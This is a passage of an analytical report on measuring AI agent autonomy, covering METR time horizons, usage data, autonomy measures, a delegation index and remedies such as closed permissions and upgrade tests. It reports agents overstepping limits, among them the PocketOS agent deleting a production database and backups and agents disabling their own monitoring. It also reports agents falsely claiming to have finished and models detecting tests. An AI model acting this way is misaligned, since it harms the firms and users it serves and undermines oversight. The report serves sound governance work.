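People are also asking more of OpenAI's agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers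 gave agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeeded more often, while people still set the research priorities.

An eight-hour task is a different instruction from a one-hour task, so these figures do not isolate the reach effect. Saved instructions might make that possible. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6 percent of Codex users use *skills*, which are stored instructions for complex workflows. If a firm runs the same stored instruction every week and the developer replaces the model between runs, the wording stays fixed while the agent's ability changes. For accounts whose permissions stayed the same, the developer could compare the means the agent used and the results it produced before and after the change. This would be the nearest equivalent, in ordinary use, of giving several models the same order to cut a cloud bill.

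### Growing ability and the time horizon

Agents became much more capable over the same period. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

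The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were wrong by about as much as people's times differ from one another, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

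These results measure growth in one part of reach, not the latitude that agents use. The owner of a model with a 27-hour horizon might never give it more than ten minutes' work. When a task has a checkable answer, the agent can choose its method but has little choice about the result. The success rate also matters, because few firms would give an agent a job it fails half the time if each failure could lose them a customer.

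Loose instructions also require judgement, which is a weaker area for models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

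Anthropic compares METR's figures with its own. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that human working time and elapsed time are not directly comparable, but still concludes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The comparison adds little support for this conclusion, though it may be true, because an agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would show the same gap while using its full ability.

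Growth rates can be compared despite the difference in units. At the pace METR measured, horizons grow about 1.8-fold in three months, and the longest Claude Code turns grew by at least that much in the three months to January. Over the six months from February to August 2025, horizons would have roughly tripled, while the longest runs of agent actions in Anthropic staff's use doubled. Use therefore grew about as fast as ability in one record and more slowly in the other, but the measures differ too much for either result to separate users' trust from the agents' ability.

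The gap between tests and use may also mean that models are less capable at real work than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found for work inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real work is that much harder for agents, users who give them short tasks are correctly judging what the agents can do, not withholding discretion that the agents could use.

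### Reports of agents going wrong

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. The agent found that some login details did not match and, according to the founder, Jer Crane, tried to fix this by deleting a cloud storage volume that held customers' data and the recent backups.

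An AI coding agent deleted a company's production database with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the company eventually recovered its data, but cautions that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own account of what it did.

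The agent could do this because it had found a token, a kind of password for programs, that allowed more than the firm realised. The command depended on that access rather than on the model's ability, so a far weaker model could have sent it. A stronger model may be more likely to look for a token and attempt a repair that nobody requested, but one incident with one model is not enough evidence to show that.

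The case also does not show that a loose instruction gave the agent wide latitude. Few people would interpret a routine job on a test system as permission to destroy live data, and Notebookcheck reports that the agent afterwards admitted breaking every safety rule it had. The deletion therefore fell outside P, the set of plans the instruction allowed. The agent acted where it should have asked, as agents often did in UnderSpecBench.

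Other failures are less clear-cut. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission for steps that nobody had approved. An agent can therefore overestimate as well as underestimate what its principal would accept, and greater ability helps only if it corrects these errors.

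*Babysitting AI Agents* covers a broader range of failures, using users' accounts on Reddit. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts until they had 120 that described a failure, sorted these into categories, and then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed. They identified 23 categories, including exceeding the scope of a request, taking consequential steps without approval, and falsely claiming to have finished.

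A language model then classified all the posts and found at least one failure in 4,367 of them, or 2.7 percent. On 95 posts that people had also judged, the model was nearly always right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures people had identified. The researchers left out cases where an agent wasn't able to do the task, so the collection concerns how agents behaved while carrying out delegated work. This makes it more relevant to drift than a list of ordinary errors would be.

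The 2.7 percent figure is the share of posts that describe a failure, not the share of tasks that failed, and people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences. The share was about 4.4 percent in the forum for Claude users and 1.2 percent in a forum mainly for people who run models on their own computers. Claude may fail more often, or its users may just delegate more work to agents and so have more to complain about.

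To learn how common the failures are, the researchers also showed descriptions of them to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. People forgot many kinds of failure without these prompts. Using up time and computing power without making progress was among the failures that most users had encountered, and exposing sensitive information was the one that the fewest had. Participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. If they are right, unprompted reports will miss many of them.

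Collections of failures can prove that a kind of failure happens and show how. The PocketOS case is good evidence that a forgotten token can turn a small mistake into a large one, and a firm can act on that without knowing how often it happens. Such collections are poor evidence of trends, because reports increase with use. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Even if agents had gone wrong at the same rate throughout, and people had been equally ready to report it, the number of reports would have grown about fivefold.

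Usage records give a rough total of agents' actions against which incidents can be compared. Anthropic classed 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls from agents built by other firms as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls, so irreversible actions can be a tiny share of what agents do and still be common enough to cause regular incidents. Some of the calls may have come from tests, and the classification depends on what Claude could infer about each call's context.

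Incident collections also leave out cases where an agent uses its discretion successfully. The OECD's incident monitor lists the PocketOS case as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) because it harmed the company and its customers. If a real airline's agent upgraded a passenger to change a flight, as Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's test, the OECD would have no reason to list it. The passenger would be pleased, and the airline might not notice that the agent had found a new use for its rules.

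## Whether measures based on instructions miss part of AI influence

The airline in that example could reread its rules and find no sign that its agent had begun to use them differently. Several published measures of AI autonomy have the same weakness. A measure has it if the result would stay the same when a developer replaced the agent's model with a more capable one and changed nothing else. Such a measure may still record the grant effect, but it can't record the reach effect.

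### Measures of how people set up an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At the fourth, the agent needs the user only to approve consequential actions or to get past an obstacle, and at the fifth, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. A new model does not change the level, because the essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision therefore has high autonomy, though it can achieve very little.

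The essay also proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, a standby user gives more help in each round, starting with approvals and moving on to advice and shared work, until the agent passes. The least help it needs determines its level. A more capable model usually needs less help, so it would get a higher level under the same design. The evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how often its developers make it ask.

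*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores agents from their *orchestration code*, the software that connects a model to its tools and to other agents. It rates five attributes at three levels each: which actions the agent can take, where it runs, how it interacts with other agents, when it consults a person, and how easily people can see what it is doing. Many of the ratings come from settings in the code. For example, an agent gets the highest autonomy rating for human involvement if its developers set it never to wait for human input.

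This method is inexpensive, and nobody has to run a risky agent to score it. Three researchers rated ten applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools. Eight of the ten applications got the top rating for actions, mostly because they let the model run code. But a model that can write only short scripts gets the same rating as one that can rebuild a firm's billing software, as long as both may run code. Cihon and colleagues leave out attributes that depend on the model, such as how specific its goals are.

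Firms can also write down what an agent may decide. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a delegation policy that sorts actions into three tiers. A hospital's agent might read charts and compare medication lists on its own, draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and never sign a discharge order. An auditor could count the actions in each tier, and the count would stay the same after an upgrade. But the policy also requires the hospital to test the boundaries between tiers whenever the model changes, and those tests could reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the text. Arora and her co-authors developed the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on real systems.

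### Scores based on use

Measures based on what agents do can change with ability only if the agent behaves differently. Anthropic had Claude score the autonomy of nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10, with higher scores when the agent seemed to be operating independently rather than following explicit human instructions. Among groups of similar calls, sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, although a trading agent can bring about far more varied outcomes than one that sends reminders. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each point on the scale and treats the scores only as comparisons.

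If a new model began renegotiating contracts without being told to, those calls might get high scores. A model that could renegotiate but didn't would score the same as one that couldn't. At best, the score measures how independently an agent uses its latitude, not how much latitude it has.

Anthropic's economic reports instead measure the share of conversations that are "directive", meaning that the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In the Claude app, this share rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had first linked the rise to better models and to users delegating whole tasks. But Claude did not become less capable that autumn, and Anthropic suggests that new product features may have encouraged people to work with it more collaboratively.

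The directive share is also a poor measure of who decides. Anthropic gives the example "Translate this paragraph into French", which is directive but leaves Claude few decisions. Anthropic added a separate autonomy scale from 1 to 5 to measure decisions, and a higher directive share can accompany lower autonomy. Of the requests that firms' software sent to Claude, 64 percent were directive, compared with 32 percent of conversations in the app, yet people in the app gave Claude more autonomy on average. Anthropic (2026) found that autonomy in the app rose slightly from November 2025 to February 2026, although collaborative use also grew.

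In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale than those in the chat app and Cowork, another of its products. The median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of exchange to produce a blog post, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used the same model, Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. To detect the reach effect, researchers would need to keep the product and the instruction fixed and change only the model.

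A model assigns these scores, so they can also change when that model changes, even if the agent does not. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the August conversations and Sonnet 4.5 to classify those from November. It had previously found that changing the classifying model usually has modest effects, but an auditor comparing two years should use the same model to score both.

The OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" directly in terms of ability, as how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. A more capable model would usually make a system more agentic. But the definition leaves out the instruction, so a powerful agent could count as equally agentic under a very strict prompt and with no restrictions.

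| Measure | What it draws on | Would a more capable model alone change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels of autonomy | The user's role | No, though the proposed assisted evaluation would change |
| Score from code | Orchestration code | No |
| Delegation policy | The written tiers | No, though the tests after an upgrade could change |
| Autonomy score, 1 to 10 | Tool calls and their context | Only if the agent acts more independently |
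| Directive share | How much back-and-forth a conversation has | Only if the back-and-forth changes |
| Autonomy scale, 1 to 5 | Decisions within a conversation | Only if the agent makes more of them |
| Agenticness | What the system can achieve | Yes, whatever the instruction permits |

None of these measures counts the materially different outcomes that an agent can bring about within its instruction.

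### The statutory index applied to a prompt

Suppose the firm gives its cloud agent a *system prompt*, standing instructions for all its work, with ten provisions. Four leave the agent a choice by telling it to reduce the bill, decide which savings to pursue first, choose how to achieve them, and judge when a saving isn't worth the disruption. The other six, such as those specifying which account to use and which currency to report in, leave no choice. The prompt also contains a spending limit and a duty to report, which are 2 of the 14 kinds of constraint that Epstein and O'Halloran counted in statutes.

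Their index gives the prompt a score of

0.4 × (1 − 2/14) = 0.34

Every model that receives the prompt gets this score. The exact number means little, because some of the 14 constraints, such as public hearings, hardly apply to a prompt. If only seven of them could apply, the score would be 0.4 × (1 − 2/7) = 0.29. The index is more useful for comparing prompts that an auditor has scored by the same rules.

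Now suppose the auditor reports both the index and the number of outcomes the agent can reach. The figures below are hypothetical and use the earlier simplified count of outcomes, which ignores the order of an agent's steps.

| Prompt | Agent | Index | Distinct permitted outcomes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weaker | 0.34 | 15 |
| Original | Abler | 0.34 | 495 |
| Adds a ban on dealing with suppliers | Abler | 0.31 | 165 |
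| Adds a rule on the format of reports | Abler | 0.31 | 495 |
| Lets the agent choose when contracts renew | Weaker | 0.43 | 15 |

The upgrade multiplies the number of outcomes by 33 but leaves the index at 0.34. The index also reflects changes to the prompt poorly. The ban on suppliers and the rule on formatting each add an eleventh provision that leaves no choice, so each lowers the index to 4/11 × 12/14 = 0.31. But the ban removes two-thirds of the more capable agent's outcomes, while the formatting rule removes none. In the last row, the firm turns a fixed provision into a choice and the index rises, but the weaker agent gains nothing because it can't deal with suppliers.

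A firm might upgrade the model and ban dealings with suppliers on the same day. The index would fall from 0.34 to 0.31, and an auditor who read only the prompts would conclude that the firm had delegated less, even though the agent's permitted outcomes had risen from 15 to 165. To separate the effects of the upgrade and the ban, the auditor needs results for both models under both prompts, because the ban removes 330 outcomes from the more capable agent and none from the weaker one.

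The two numbers should stay separate. Multiplying them would count the prompt's restrictions twice, because the number of outcomes already excludes anything the prompt forbids.

An actual count of permitted outcomes would require something like the experiment with the simulated firm, so it would be much harder and take far longer than calculating the index. Two auditors could also easily list different outcomes, but they would probably agree more closely on the index. A sensible compromise would be to calculate the index for every prompt and count outcomes only for agents that could do serious damage.

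### From latitude to influence

An agent's *influence* is how much its choices change the outcome, compared with what would have happened if the principal had chosen. An agent can have a lot of latitude but little influence. If the third cloud agent could move the firm to any of ten suppliers but always picks the one its manager would have picked, it saves her a lot of work but doesn't change the outcome.

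Influence can even fall as latitude grows. Suppose the weaker agent makes 100 decisions in a month, and the manager would have made 20 of them differently. She notices and reverses half of those, so 10 remain. The more capable agent makes 1,000 decisions but understands the firm better, so she still disagrees with 20. It also keeps clearer records, which help her reverse 15 of those, so 5 remain. The numbers are invented, and the example gives every decision equal weight, whether it renames a file or commits the firm to a three-year contract. But it shows that a rise in latitude does not necessarily bring an equal rise in influence.

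Unused latitude still matters to the firm because an outsider might trick the agent, or the agent's next model might have different preferences. Either could lead to outcomes the manager would never have chosen. A firm that measures only influence could miss this risk until after the damage has occurred.

Checks can also limit an agent's influence. Anthropic found that 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Like Anthropic's other figures on human involvement, this is an upper bound. Permissions restrict an agent before it acts, so they also reduce its latitude. Backups, refunds and the right to cancel a contract don't reduce latitude, but they limit influence by letting people undo some of the agent's work.

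Shavit and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that a user asks to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. With a longer refund period, the user might have lost only a few minutes. The airline could also have prevented the purchase by asking for a person's consent before taking payment. The agent's influence depends partly on the airline's rules, which the user's instruction does not mention.

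Some checks restrict an agent less than they appear to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares an agent that can earn money on its own with one that can do so only after a simple approval. The two pose similar risks in practice, though a safety framework might rate the first as more dangerous. If a tired manager approves everything, a measure that treats approval as a strong constraint will understate how much the agent decides.

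Influence across a whole economy also depends on how many agents there are and how similar their choices are. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same model with the same prompt, and after an upgrade most of their agents switch to the same cloud provider. Each manager might have approved the switch, in which case no agent has influenced its own firm by the definition above. But together the agents have changed the market for cloud services, perhaps more than any manager would have wanted. The index would still be 0.34 at every firm.

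### The developer's standing rules

An agent's full instruction includes both the firm's prompt and the developer's general rules for how the model should interpret requests. These rules can change from one model to the next. If a more capable model comes with stricter rules on scope, the same prompt may permit fewer plans.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, says they should act within an agreed scope of autonomy and control side effects. Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution for Claude, says the model should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed. Under such rules, an agent told to "reduce our cloud bill" should consider both what the words permit and what the firm would probably accept.

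On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to keep people in control of its AI. The code is to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026) and covers the company's in-house models (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Under the code, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

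That last rule could affect cases like the simulated airline, where Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a passenger in order to change a flight. An agent under Microsoft's rule would have to refuse if the upgrade counts as a way around the ban on changes, but could go ahead if it counts as an ordinary use of two permitted acts. The general rule does not settle which description is right, so the agent still has to judge.

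Rules on scope therefore weaken the reach effect without necessarily removing it. If a developer's new rule stopped the more capable cloud agent from approaching suppliers unless the user had mentioned them, the effect would be the same as that of the firm's own ban on suppliers, which still leaves this agent with 11 times as many outcomes as the weaker one. A rule that restricted the agent to what its predecessor did would cancel the growth, but few people would pay for an upgrade that did nothing new. Developers can also loosen their rules, for instance after complaints that a model asks too many questions.

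An instruction-based measure could include these rules if auditors collected them along with the prompt. It would then record a published change as a grant or restriction, even though the developer made the change and the firm may not have noticed. But a rule influences a model mainly through training, and the text alone doesn't show how well the training worked. The programming experiments showed that the same prohibition can restrict one model much more than another. Two models with the same published rules may therefore interpret the cloud-bill instruction differently.

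To keep the comparison fair, an auditor should record the model, the version of the developer's rules, the system prompt and the user's request each time. Strictly, the reach effect is the difference that remains when all the written rules stay the same. A firm that wants to know how an upgrade will affect its business may care more about the combined effect of new abilities and new rules, because it will usually get both together.

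### Closed permissions

A firm can limit the reach effect by giving the agent a closed list of permitted actions and an account that allows only those actions. If the account also allows other actions, such as signing contracts, the restriction depends on the agent choosing to follow the list.

The list also has to be closed in practice. In the framework that Cihon and colleagues studied, developers can give a model particular tools or let it run any code it writes. The second option leaves the list far from closed. By default, the framework runs code inside a container, which keeps the agent from directly changing the computer it runs on, but the agent can still reach the internet. A firm that checked only whether the container was on might greatly underestimate the agent's reach.

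A closed list also needs rules about how the agent may combine the actions on it. Arora and colleagues suggest that a policy should forbid conflicting combinations of tools and require a check by a person or a fixed program before later steps that change a system. The airline could have required a check whenever a conversation included both an upgrade and a change of flight. That would have worked only if someone had anticipated the combination, or if the airline had checked every change that followed another.

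The main drawback of closed permissions is that the agent can't find savings nobody anticipated, and finding them may be why the firm bought a better model. Closed permissions suit work where the firm knows the useful actions in advance, such as resizing servers, better than work where it wants new ideas. A firm could instead let the agent propose any plan but carry out only those on the list. The agent would then influence the firm through its proposals, particularly if managers accept most of them.

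### Expiry and renewal

An instruction could also expire when the model changes. The principal would then have to decide again how much to delegate, as the principals in the formal models do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that work this way. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

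The level on such a certificate might not change after an upgrade, even if the agent could do much more. Renewing the certificate would still give people a chance to notice the difference. For the cloud agent, the prompt could name the model it applies to and say what should happen if the model changes. The agent might go back to listing idle servers until the finance director renews the wider instruction. The firm would lose some savings but would not have to switch the agent off. Software around the agent should enforce this, because a model may not reliably identify its own version.

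Expiry has two practical weaknesses. The firm depends on its vendor to announce each change, unless it can choose a fixed version of the model. And if new versions arrive every few weeks, the finance director may renew the instruction without reading it, just as users come to approve actions without looking. Renewal should include some evidence of what the new model does differently.

### Tests with a fixed prompt

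Periodic tests can provide that evidence. Before the upgrade, the firm can run a smaller version of the experiment proposed earlier, using its own prompt, a copy of its systems, and only the old and new models. Testing is the only one of the three remedies that measures the reach effect directly, but it does not by itself restrict what the agent can do.

Tests of known limits are easier to automate. The hospital could check after every upgrade that its agent still refuses to sign discharge orders and refers conflicts between medication records to a clinician. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes RAMPART, a tool that turns the findings of *red teams*, people who look for a system's faults, into tests that developers can repeat as the system changes. Such tests show whether a new model breaks a known limit. They will usually miss a new method that no limit covers, so the hospital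 also needs runs in which the agent can pursue its goal freely.

Those runs are useful only if the copy offers more options than the old agent could use. If the simulated suppliers never answer emails, a model that can negotiate will look the same as one that can't. The firm should also keep its tests private, because developers might train new models on published tests. Even then, a model may detect that it is being tested, as some did in the vending machine simulations.

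A firm can combine the three remedies by keeping the old model in service under its existing permissions while it tests the new one. If the new model renegotiates a contract during the test, the finance director can decide whether to allow that before the model deals with real suppliers. She then writes her decision into the prompt, where an auditor who reads only instructions can find it.
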